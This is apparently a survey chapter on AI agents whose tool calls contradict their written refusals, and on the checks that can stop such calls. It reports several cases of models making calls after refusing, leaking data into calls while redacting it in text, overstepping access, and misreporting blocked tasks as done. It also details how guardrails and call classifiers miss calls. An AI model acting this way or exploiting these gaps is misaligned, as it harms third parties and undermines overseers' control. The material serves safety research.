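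The gap between what the model said and what it did was widest for GPT-5.2 when the prompt encouraged tool use. It refused in 266 runs, but in 211 of them (79.3 percent) it also attempted a forbidden call, so an operator could not rely on a refusal as evidence that no call had been attempted.

These figures don't show that the model had decided to refuse before it acted. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last message, so a model that queried the records, saw what they contained and then declined to share them also counts as a gap. They argue that the query is a violation either way, since it reaches the data source when it runs. They are right from the recipient's point of view, but a model that decides to refuse after seeing the records has a different fault from one that makes the call after deciding to refuse.

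Some of the refusals may only be reports of a blocked call. In a third of the runs, the software denied forbidden calls, and a model that then wrote "I cannot access those records" would count as refusing. Cartagena and Teixeira counted 511 gaps in the runs without blocking. Their published rates imply about 1,000 in total, so about half of all gaps seem to have come from the runs with blocking. They don't say how many of the 219 came from those runs.

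The tools were also mock-ups that returned data without requiring a login. Most represented the operator's own records, so many of these calls would not have reached a third party in real use. An agent that opens a client file after refusing to might well run a web search after refusing that too, but the study didn't test this.

### What prompts and blocking changed

The wording of the system prompt changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for Claude and 57 for GPT-5.2, with the other models in between. Of 18 comparisons between pairs of prompts, 16 remained statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. An operator could therefore make an agent much more or less likely to send forbidden requests by adding a few sentences to the system prompt.

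Unlike the other models, DeepSeek made fewer forbidden calls when the prompt encouraged tool use than when the prompt was neutral. It made fewer calls of every kind with the encouraging prompt, and the researchers could not explain why.

Claude's high scores also came largely from making no calls, which it did in 74 percent of runs under the neutral prompt. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 percent of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools, not from better judgement. But these requests were for forbidden data, so making no call was usually the right response, and it protected people's records whatever the reason for it. Claude triggered the forbidden-call rules in none of its 648 legitimate runs, though this doesn't show that it completed the tasks.

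Blocking forbidden calls reduced LEAK rates by 6 to 31 points under the neutral prompt, because the models no longer received the data. It did not detectably reduce attempts, though the test could have missed a reduction smaller than 10 to 13 points. The design made any reduction unlikely, because each run started afresh and the model received no sign of the blocking until the software denied a call, by which time the attempt already counted. A test of deterrence would have to warn the model beforehand or count what it tries after a denial. Cartagena and Teixeira leave this for later work, though they noticed that some models stopped, some tried other tools, and a few reported finishing a task that the software had blocked.

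Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, simulated a bank that forbade transfers above $1,000 and the splitting of larger sums. Without tools, Llama 3.1 never suggested breaking the rules, but with tools its violation rate reached 85 percent in one group of tasks. In another group, which required some arithmetic, it attempted forbidden transfers in 82 percent of cases when the software blocked them, but completed a violation in only 41 percent of cases when the software let them through. Counting only completed transfers would therefore have understated how often the model tried.

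### The decision to call, before the page arrives

*Tool admission* is the model's decision to make a call, which comes before it sees what the tool returns. Nawal and colleagues isolated this decision by giving the model a web address with each of 296 harmful requests, so it did not have to write a search or choose among results. As a control, they asked the model to summarise the same page. All seven open models fetched the page for at least 95 percent of the summaries, so a lower rate on the harmful requests was not due to trouble using the tool.

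A model can also give a harmful answer without fetching anything, by using what it learned in training. The study therefore splits the probability of a harmful answer in two:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

The vertical bar means "given". Mistral-7B made a call for 7.8 percent of the harmful requests, and all of its answers to those requests were harmful. It answered the other 92.2 percent without a call, and 64.5 percent of those answers were harmful. The overall share of harmful answers is therefore 0.078 × 1.00 + 0.922 × 0.645, or about 0.67. Counting only the harmful answers that followed a call would have put Mistral-7B's harm at 7.8 percent and ranked it the safest of the seven models.

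| Model | Made a call | Harmful answer after a call | Harmful answer without a call | All harmful answers | Calls with a written refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 30.4% | 12.2% | 42.6% | 27.5% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 64.9% | 4.7% | 69.6% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 42.2% | 0.0% | 42.2% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 32.8% | 0.0% | 32.8% | 23.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% | 0.0% |
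| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 78.0% | 0.7% | 78.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 54.4% | 1.4% | 55.7% | 43.2% |

The last column is a share of the calls, while the others are shares of all harmful requests. Across the seven models, 33.6 percent of the calls on harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn. Nawal and colleagues say the model declines after making the call. Their labels show only that the turn contained both a call and a refusal, so the order is uncertain here too.

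Sometimes a model refused, fetched the page and then gave the harmful answer anyway. Mistral-Nemo wrote a refusal alongside 46.6 percent of its calls, but 86.8 percent of its calls led to a harmful answer, so at least a third of its calls must have had both.

All seven models are small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and today's leading systems may behave differently. But Nawal and colleagues also measured the call decision in three closed commercial models, which fetched the page for 21 to 44 percent of the harmful requests. They also found that combining a safety warning with a more restrictive description of the tool lowered the average call rate of six open models from 57.4 to 43.2 percent, although Qwen's rate rose slightly.

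### What one call would have to cost

The total in the table's fifth column counts only harmful answers, because Nawal and colleagues assign no penalty to the call itself. Their figures show how much this choice can matter.

Let c be the harm done by one call, measured in harmful answers. If c is 0.4, ten calls do as much harm as four harmful answers. For every 100 harmful requests, the total harm is then:

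- Llama-3.1-8B: 42.2 + 70.3c
- Mistral-7B: 67.2 + 7.8c

Llama is clearly better when c is zero. The totals are equal when 25.0 = 62.5c, or c = 0.4, and Mistral is better above that. If a call is as harmful as a harmful answer (c = 1), Llama's total is 112.5 and Mistral's is 75.0.

Among the seven models compared, Llama-3.2-3B scores best until c reaches about 0.49. Granite is then best up to about 0.67, and Mistral-7B is best above that. Granite overtakes Llama-3.1-8B when c is only about 0.015, because their answers are almost equally harmful but Granite makes far fewer calls.

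The right value of c depends on the call. For a single visit to a public page, 0.4 is probably too high. For a search that reveals a takeover, or a false tip to the police, c could be well above 1. The calculation is only an illustration, since it uses the same c for every call and takes its call rates from a tool that fetched stored pages. The same models might be more reluctant to send an email or delete a file.

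When Nawal and colleagues asked for protective or educational help on the same sensitive topics, Mistral-7B used the tool for only 33.4 percent of requests, while the other six models used it for nearly all of them. An operator who chose Mistral-7B to avoid harmful calls would also lose many legitimate ones.

Cartagena and Teixeira's main measure has the opposite bias. It counts a run as unsafe if the model makes a forbidden call, whatever the model writes, and as TC-safe otherwise, even if the answer is harmful. A study that reported harmful calls and harmful answers separately would let each operator choose a value of c.

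### Requests that models refuse in chat but carry out with tools

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a model that refuses a request in conversation also refuses to carry it out with tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half harmful and half benign, in matched sets of three: a chat version with no tools, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. They used twenty fixed rules to identify unsafe calls, such as retrieving protected health information or making a transfer without authorisation.

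Their main measure takes only the harmful requests that a model refused in chat. The gap is the share of these for which the same model made an unsafe call when it had tools:

gap = (requests refused in chat with an unsafe call in the tool version) ÷ (all requests refused in chat)

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Gap with tools | Gap with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
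| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's gap was more than twice as large. Command R had the smallest gap mainly because it seldom used tools. It made a call on only 11 percent of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

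Both models were still less likely to make an unsafe call on requests they had refused in chat. The published rates imply that Llama made an unsafe call on about 23 percent of the harmful requests it had refused in chat, compared with 48 percent of those it had not. For Qwen, the figures were about 52 and 62 percent, so its chat refusals were a weak predictor of what it would do with tools.

Some of the gap may come from the wording of the prompts rather than the availability of tools, because the chat prompts never mention tools and the matching prompts name them. The software recorded the calls without executing them, so the study shows what the models requested but not what would have happened next.

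Gupta and colleagues give two examples of a refusal and a call in the same turn, both from Gemma. In one, the model wrote that it could only demonstrate how it would use a search tool, and that it had "only *simulated* the tool call" and would not execute it. But the log contains a search for a case file with the option for privileged material switched on. The software may have treated the demonstration as a real request. If so, the call did not contradict the refusal, but the search engine or database would still receive it.

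### What changes inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a refusal signal in the numbers a model computes internally. They averaged these numbers separately over harmful and benign chat prompts, and took the difference between the averages as the signal's direction. They then measured how strong the signal was just before the model began its reply.

The signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, all except Llama. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. The prediction scored between 0.76 and 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

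If the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. Resetting the signal to its level in the matching chat prompt eliminated 13 to 34 percent of the unsafe calls in four models, and 90 percent in Gemma. In most of these cases, the model no longer made any call. Of the calls the models still made, 80 to 96 percent were unsafe. Strengthening the signal further was no more selective. In Mistral and Llama, a signal strong enough to stop nearly all unsafe calls also stopped almost nine in ten legitimate ones.

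The signal also probably does not represent refusal in every model. Removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse harmful chat requests more often, when it should have made them refuse less often. Only Command R's signal passed a standard check that removing it leaves ordinary replies largely unchanged. The measurements better support using the signal to warn of an unsafe call than to explain one.

### Testing the proposed causes

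*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight open models were less likely to refuse when they had tools, even when their internal states indicated the same level of harm. From those internal states, the researchers could still distinguish harmful requests from benign ones almost as well as in conversation. This is evidence against the explanation that models fail to detect the harm in a request when they have tools.

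The researchers also measured how different parts of the setup affected refusals. In plain conversation, Llama-3.1-8B refused 94 percent of the harmful requests, and a system prompt that described it as an agent made little difference. Its refusal rate fell to 55 percent when the researchers added the tools but told it to answer in prose, and to 10 percent when they told it to act. The other models showed the same pattern, mostly with smaller drops. The scoring could account for part of each drop, because a second model judged refusals in conversation, but the researchers scored the tests with tools by checking whether the model had made the relevant call.

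Cartagena and Teixeira's *dual pathway hypothesis* proposes that models produce text and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the text. Their best evidence is that GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced personal data with "[REDACTED]" in its message while putting the real data into a tool call. Rodríguez and colleagues provide some support. They found that seven of the eight models rely on partly different internal units to represent harm in the two settings, but could not determine which stage of training caused the difference.

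The two processes can't be entirely separate, though. A safety prompt reduced forbidden calls in all six of Cartagena and Teixeira's models, so written instructions affect the choice of calls. Nawal and colleagues tested the connection more directly by training their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with normal answers. None of the examples involved a tool.

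This training worked best in three models, though all three still made many harmful calls. The call rate on harmful requests fell from 70.3 to 50.7 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, from 84.5 to 29.7 percent in Hermes and from 89.9 to 28.4 percent in Mistral-Nemo, while all three still fetched at least 94.9 percent of the pages they had to summarise. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but it fetched only 80.7 percent of the pages for summaries. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool altogether, and Qwen began to produce repeated fragments of tool calls. Each model was trained only once, so another run might turn out differently.

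Nawal and colleagues found that models already take the request into account before they call. Replacing the harmful action in a request with a neutral one, such as "describe", changed the call rate by 19 points on average, and replacing the harmful topic changed it by 8. This is evidence against another explanation for the calls, that models always fetch a page first to decide whether the request is acceptable, because such models would have called equally often in every version. Fetching first would be a reasonable habit if it had no effects on anyone else.

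Some models rely on outside safeguards to decide whether a call should go through. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it and resolved to follow proper security practices. It then requested four secret credentials, reasoning that the access controls would stop it if it lacked permission. The controls blocked the requests in that run, but two thirds of the runs had no such controls. A keyword search classified 87 percent of Claude's unsafe runs as cases where the model acknowledged a risk and then acted, though the search's error rate is unknown.

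*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that tool use weakened written refusals in models that handle images as well as text. The paper suggests that the original request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate, and the model concentrates on reporting what it found. Repeating the request and the image before the final answer partly restored the refusals. This loss of prominence could explain why Mistral-Nemo refuses, fetches a page and then answers, but not why it makes the first call, when there are no results yet.

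### Models that made no harmful changes

A much larger test, *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026), found that the gap varies widely and that some models avoid it. The test included 194,400 trials with 30 models in five languages. In each trial, the model received a plainly unethical workplace request, such as filtering out female job applicants, and had access to 21 ordinary tools.

The models made a substantive call, meaning one that could change something and had real content in its inputs, in 16,822 trials. A second model judged that 8.57 percent of these trials included a harmful call accompanied by a refusal or an ethical objection. Qwen3-14B, for instance, objected that a bribe was illegal while attempting to arrange it. When the researchers replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69 percent of those made despite a refusal or objection changed the company's records or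 files.

The 8.57 percent figure is uncertain. In a sample of 83 Portuguese cases, one of the researchers agreed with only two thirds of the judge's labels of this kind, and the judge also missed some cases. Correcting for both errors gives an estimate of 12.9 percent, with a plausible range of 4.9 to 24.1 percent.

Half of Llama-4-Scout's substantive calls fell into this category. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls, so they had no gap to measure. Gemini completed all 110 of its legitimate tasks with the same kinds of tools, so a model can refuse harmful actions and still carry out useful ones.

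This result does not cover read-only calls, which Bonás and colleagues excluded from the count. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 still fetched a web page for 21.3 percent of the harmful requests. The same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone had asked it to do something harmful that day, so a test of whether it refuses harmful requests would not have predicted the tip.

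## When safety checks run relative to the call

A test of refusals would not have predicted Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip, so an operator also needs software that can stop a call before the request is sent, whatever the model decides. The table places the possible checks on a timeline of Corvane's search. The times are invented.

| Time | What happens | Check at this point | What it can still prevent |
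|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The employee's question arrives | Request check | Every call, if the agent waits for the check |
| 0.6 s | The model finishes writing the search | Pre-execution check | This search and later calls |
| 0.7 s | The search engine receives the query | None | Only later calls |
| 1.1 s | The results come back | Result check | Calls that hidden instructions in the results might cause |
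| 2.5 s | The model finishes its answer | Answer check | A harmful answer, and any image or link in it that would load on display |

The request check has the least information, because it runs before the model writes a query. It could detect a question about a takeover, but could not predict that the agent will search for Tarnfield by name. A *pre-execution check* tests the proposed call, so it has the exact words and destination. The rules that limit which addresses ChatGPT and Claude may open are checks of this kind.

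A result check can't stop the call that fetched the result, but it runs before the next one. If a page on Tarnfield's website contained hidden instructions, software could flag them before the model acted on them. An answer check could have stopped EchoLeak, because the browser sent the request only when it displayed the answer, but it can't stop a call the agent has already made.

### Parallel and blocking checks in OpenAI's Agents SDK

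OpenAI calls these checks *guardrails* in its Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents. An input guardrail examines the user's request, often with a smaller and cheaper model. By default, it runs at the same time as the agent. If it finds a problem, it stops the run with an error, but OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that by then the model "may already have consumed tokens or run tools". A developer can turn off parallel running so that the agent waits for the guardrail's result.

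Suppose Corvane forbids questions about unannounced takeovers, and its input guardrail takes 0.9 seconds to detect such a question. The model and the search take as long as they do in the timeline.

| Arrangement | Does the Tarnfield query get out? | Delay for a permitted request |
|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail in parallel | Yes, 0.2 seconds before the guardrail decides | None |
| Input guardrail first, then the agent | No | 0.9 seconds, once |
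| Both start together, but software holds the first call until the guardrail decides | No | 0.3 seconds, once |
| A 0.2-second check on each proposed call | No, if the check recognises the query | 0.2 seconds per call |

With a parallel guardrail, a forbidden query reaches a third party whenever the model can write and send it before the guardrail decides. If the model reasoned for five seconds before its first call, the guardrail would decide first, and the parallel setting would look safe in testing. If Corvane later switched to a faster model, forbidden queries could start reaching third parties even though nobody had changed the guardrail.

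The user or developer may not notice that a call went out before the check blocked it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* includes sample code that prints "Guardrail blocked the request" when the error occurs. The sample makes the agent wait for the check, so the message is accurate. A developer who copied the code without the line that turns off parallel running would get the same message after the search engine had received the query.

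A developer could build the third arrangement in the table as a compromise. The model starts work immediately, and the user waits for the guardrail only if it is still running when the first call is ready. The guardrail still checks only the request, so it would miss a revealing word that the agent adds later.

OpenAI's tool guardrails check each proposed tool call before it runs and can reject it. They can also inspect the result afterwards. In the example, the checks would add 2.4 seconds to a dozen calls made one after another. But tool guardrails cover only tools that the developer has written as functions, not tools that OpenAI hosts, such as web search, or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running commands and editing files. If Corvane's agent used OpenAI's hosted search, a tool guardrail would not check the Tarnfield query.

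Systems with several agents have another gap, because input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final answer. If a reception agent at Corvane passed the question to a research agent, an input guardrail on the research agent would not run. OpenAI advises developers to put validation "next to the tool that creates the side effect". For authorised cybersecurity work, it also tells them to deny the action if the reviewer times out or is unavailable.

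### Calls sent before the model has decided

Some systems save time with *speculative tool execution*, in which software predicts the model's next call and sends it before the model has finished generating its own. The software keeps the result only if the two calls match.

*SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses the model itself to predict the tool call. As soon as the model begins to reason, the software starts a second copy from the same point and makes it write a tool call immediately. If the copy is confident about which tool to use, the software runs the call while the original continues reasoning. On 165 research questions with real web search, this reduced the median time per question from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds and the 95th-percentile time from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds. Accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point.

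The early guesses get the tool right far more often than its inputs. On those research questions, the copy named the right tool 98.3 percent of the time at the start of the reasoning, but its inputs matched exactly just 7.6 percent of the time. By the end of the reasoning, the inputs matched 97.5 percent of the time. The confidence test covers only the tool's name, so the software can predict a web search with high confidence and still send the wrong query.

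When the guess is wrong, the software discards the result and makes the right call. *ETA* (2026), which describes a related method, calls speculation "lossless" because the agent never sees the result of a wrong guess. But the search engine still received the wrong query. In one SPORK simulation without the confidence test, 155 tasks produced 154 discarded calls. When a smaller model made the guesses, there were 317.

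Speculation can also bypass the model's own caution. After more reasoning, Corvane's model might look up the general merger thresholds without naming Tarnfield, or not search at all, but an early guess could already have sent the name. In 11 turns where the model had decided against using any tool, nine of the forced guesses were calls that Bai and colleagues think it should have made. They count this as a benefit, but if the model ought to refuse a request, the same mechanism could send the forbidden call.

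SPORK guesses calls only to tools that their developer has marked as read-only. This prevents a wrong guess from deleting a file, but the recipient still learns what the guess contained. In *Ghost Tool Calls*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) describe a tenant who asks about the penalty for leaving a lease early. The agent searches for tenancy law, which it needs, and speculatively searches for available apartments, eviction law and loan rates, which it does not. The tenant never mentioned eviction or money trouble, but the companies that received the searches now have a record suggesting both.

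In the main test of this effect, a language model read the outgoing calls from 30 tasks and tried to pick each task's sensitive topic from a list. It succeeded 44 percent of the time without speculation and 97 percent with it. Allowing only read-only tools left the figure at 97 percent, as did deleting sensitive details from the agent's records afterwards. Rewriting the speculative calls in more general terms before sending them lowered it to 53 percent, and sending them to a local substitute, such as a stored copy, lowered it to 42 percent.

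The size of the effect depends on how freely the system guesses. The test agent typically sent eight guesses per task and abandoned more than 80 percent of them, whereas SPORK commits to at most one guess per turn. On a larger set with 150 topics, the observer identified only about 10 percent even when every guess was sent.

A system can avoid the disclosure by running its guesses where outsiders can't see them. Liu, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents*, run them on an isolated copy of the agent's environment and still cut the time for a set of simulated telecom tasks by 18.6 percent. Corvane could do this with its own database but not with Google.

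### Labels that say what a tool does

A pre-execution check needs a basis for deciding which calls to stop, and the simplest is the label on the tool. Under the Model Context Protocol, whoever writes the tool's server sets the labels, and the application running the agent decides what to do with them. Besides the read-only and open-world labels, a *destructive* label marks tools that may delete or overwrite something. A tool that changes its environment but isn't destructive makes only "additive" updates.

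By this definition, the tools behind several of the earlier harms are not destructive, because the false police tip, the visa applications and the AI Village emails all added something to someone else's system. An honest developer could label a form-submission tool as non-destructive, and an application that warns users only about destructive tools would submit the form without a warning.

A label also describes a tool rather than a particular use of it. The Model Context Protocol schema gives web search as its example of an open-world tool, and a search about the weather has the same label as a search about Tarnfield's merger threshold.

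The designers disagreed about how useful the labels could be. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how an application could use information it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted applications to ignore all labels from untrusted servers. The project chose to call every label a hint and let each application decide how much to rely on it. According to the Model Context Protocol project's March post, most applications trust any server the user has installed, and none showed the labels in its approval prompts.

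GitHub and OpenAI have drafted labels for trust and sensitivity, which might help an application detect when private data is about to reach an outside tool. The labels would have the same weakness if an untrusted server wrote them.

### Asking the user each time

A confirmation prompt, which the protocol's specification also recommends, comes at the right time because the software has the complete call but has not yet sent it. In OpenAI's kit, a tool that needs approval pauses the run, which the operator can save and resume once someone has decided.

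The weakness of asking users to approve calls beforehand is that they stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt during a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

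The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than a programmer with real files. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most of its prompts with an automatic check. The true rate for careful users is probably higher than 13.6 percent, but the decline over a session is a concern for any agent that makes dozens of searches. For example, Corvane's employee might read the first query closely and approve the twelfth without looking.

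Users were more critical when Claude Code showed them a plan for the whole task, and they rejected 39 percent of plans. Some of those rejections were probably about the quality of the work rather than safety. Still, an operator might get more attention from users by asking them once which sites the agent may contact and what it may tell them, then enforcing the answer in software.

### A classifier that checks each call

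Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a check by a second model before a command runs. In the experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six of the commands it would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked only to 943.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the check works:

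1. Calls that only read or search local files, and edits inside the user's project, go ahead without the classifier. Web fetches, shell commands and calls to outside tools do not.
2. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls. The software removes the agent's explanations and everything its tools returned.
3. A fast first stage decides whether to flag the call, and leans towards doing so.
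4. A second stage reasons about each flagged call and either allows or blocks it.

The classifier does not see the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision to approve a call. The monitors that missed Mythos 5's recklessness had relied on the model's account of its environment. The classifier does not see tool results either, which keeps most injected instructions from reaching it. A separate check scans the results before the agent receives them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

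Together, the two stages blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless calls among 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees. They missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

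The check has stopped at least one disclosure to outsiders. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. Auto mode would be less likely to stop a search like Corvane's, because the employee did ask about Tarnfield's merger clearance. A classifier that checks for actions beyond the user's request would probably find nothing wrong.

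After a block, the agent may look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, manual approval returns. Letting the agent continue makes false alarms less disruptive, but it also gives the agent more chances to get a bad call through. If the classifier had a 17 percent chance of missing each attempt, independent of the others, at least one of three would pass about 43 percent of the time. Similar attempts are likely to get similar verdicts, so the real figure may well be lower.

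Anthropic introduced a stricter check for its own model tests after the break-ins. A classifier watches for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending a test does little harm, but a customer would soon tire of an agent that stopped at every false alarm.

Blocking protects the recipient even if the model keeps trying. Cartagena and Teixeira found that forbidden attempts continued, but the data stopped reaching the models.

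### Tracking where data came from

*Data-flow enforcement* replaces a judgement about each call with rules about the data in it. At Corvane, it might work like this:

1. Software labels each source the agent reads. The acquisition files are confidential, and a competition authority's website is public.
2. Each tool has a list of labels it may receive. Web search may receive only public data.
3. When the agent copies or combines data, the result keeps the strictest label of its sources.
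4. Before a call runs, software compares the labels on its contents with the tool's list, and blocks the call if they conflict.

If an injected instruction led the agent to put Tarnfield's purchase price in a web address, the price would still carry its confidential label and the software would block the request.

Step 3 is the hard part because a language model reads all its sources together, and nobody can say for certain which of them shaped a particular query. If the software labels everything the model writes after opening a confidential file as confidential, the agent can no longer search the web. Labeling only text that matches the file lets the agent leak its contents by rewording them.

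Mohammadi and colleagues tested two kinds of tracking on speculative calls. One blocked calls whose text matched a list of sensitive sources, and the other tracked labels for each field of a call. The table shows results from 30 tasks about health, employment and finance, each run three times. A language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

| Treatment of early guesses | Sensitive topic identified | Score for completing the task |
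|---|---|---|
| Send them all | 25.6% | 0.783 |
| Block matching text | 10.0% | 0.828 |
| Track each field | 12.2% | 0.800 |
| Rewrite in general terms | 3.3% | 0.794 |
| Use a local substitute | 0.0% | 0.794 |
| Make no guesses | 6.7% | 0.833 |

Tracking did not measurably reduce task completion, since the score differences are all within the margin of error. But an agent can usually manage without an early guess, and blocking a call that the task depends on would probably reduce completion more.

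The researchers also built a stronger version, modelled on an earlier system called FIDES, and tested it on the set of 150 tasks. The observer identified the topic in 13.1 percent of runs, no improvement on the 10.4 percent when every guess went out. The system had to let search terms reach the search engine, and those terms gave away the topic. Rewriting the terms reduced the figure to 2.9 percent.

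This limitation would affect Corvane too. Its secret was in the employee's question, so the software could block the search only if it labeled the question confidential. Every useful query about Tarnfield's merger clearance would then carry the same label, and the agent would need a local source or someone's permission to continue.

The labels also have to be correct. The prototype labelled calls by fixed rules, and when Mohammadi and colleagues compared its labels with a stronger model's, it scored only 0.10 out of 1 for recognising sensitive inputs, but 0.59 for destinations. This suggests that an operator can more easily list the places confidential data may go than recognise every sentence that contains it.

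## How safety policies should treat effects that precede the answer

Software can hold a call, check it or track the data in it, but someone first has to decide which calls are unacceptable. AI companies publish rules on this for their models, and governments have begun to advise companies that deploy agents. This guidance generally calls for care before an agent sends an email or deletes a file, but focuses less on what a search reveals to third parties.

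### Side effects in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, its public description of how they should behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. The examples include purchases, emails, deleted files and tool requests "(including web GET requests) that contain sensitive user data". The rule therefore covers a search or page fetch if the request contains such data, even though the HTTP standard classes GET requests as safe.

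In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about a tax credit and mentions their income and Social Security number. The agent finds a page that recommends opening a web address that contains both. Opening it breaks the rule, however good the agent's answer is. The case is easy because the page is suspicious and a Social Security number is obviously sensitive. Corvane's search has neither warning sign, so the model would have to infer that "Tarnfield Instruments" is sensitive when it appears beside "merger notification threshold".

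The same edition requires a *scope of autonomy*, an understanding between user and agent about which goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. For example, before booking a business trip to London, the agent confirms a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit. OpenAI suggests storing the scope as a structured record so that software can enforce it. The record has fields for permitted tools, cost and time, but none specifically for what the agent may reveal and to whom. An operator could add limits on disclosure under the constraints on each tool.

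OpenAI also forbids the model from acting as a whistleblower or contacting a user's colleague on its own initiative to settle a dispute. These rules would cover unrequested reports to regulators, even if the model is right about the wrongdoing.

### What changed in October 2026

Each rule in OpenAI's Model Spec has a level of authority. Nobody can override a *root* rule, but a user or developer can override a *user-level* rule with an explicit instruction. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values and moved the side-effects principle from root to user level. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the two latest editions, the model now needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user heavily in ways the request did not imply, or that harm other people more than social norms accept.

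The writer Zvi Mowshowitz also compares the editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He regrets the lower level, but reports the AI model Opus's assessment that this made no practical difference, because users could already approve side effects. That is reasonable for side effects that fall on the user, who can decide to accept them, but it works less well for outsiders. If Corvane authorises its agent to email anyone, the recipients have no place in the chain of command and cannot object.

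Root rules still offer them some protection. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on using these rules to prevent lawbreaking and the exposure of private personal information. But Tarnfield's name is not personal information, and searching for it is probably legal.

Another root rule requires the model to treat side effects as real unless it is explicitly instructed otherwise, even if someone describes the task as a simulation. A similar rule would have applied to Anthropic's models, which had been told their task was a simulation before they broke into real companies. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since an action's intended effects are equally real. When a model submits a practice form, the submission is an intended effect, so the wording should cover both.

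The new edition also has a section on context, such as memories and earlier conversations. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, explains that it requires "contextual integrity", meaning that information suitable for a private reply may be out of place in an email, a Slack message or a document. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, gives the example of a user who wants to tell colleagues about a change of restaurant. The model must not mention the pregnancy she confided in another conversation. The same principle should apply to search queries, because the search company receives them. But a model that learns mainly from examples of messages to people may not apply it to searches.

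The Spec describes OpenAI's goal, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. In OpenAI's own evaluations of compliance with the Spec, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Those scores combine many kinds of behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how often a model puts private information in a query.

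### Anthropic's constitution and Singapore's framework

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, it asks Claude to weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, whether the people affected consented, and whether Claude would cause it directly. Anthropic also wants Claude to hold uninstructed actions to a higher standard than instructed ones. Claude should be especially careful with potentially destructive actions, and the best time to ask a person is usually just before taking one.

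The constitution also tells Claude to handle information responsibly and not to harm third parties on a user's behalf. These duties are broad enough to cover a revealing search, but the advice about pausing mainly concerns destructive actions, and the Tarnfield query isn't destructive. Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of concluding that a situation is unreal, the mistake Mythos 5 made in the cybersecurity tests.

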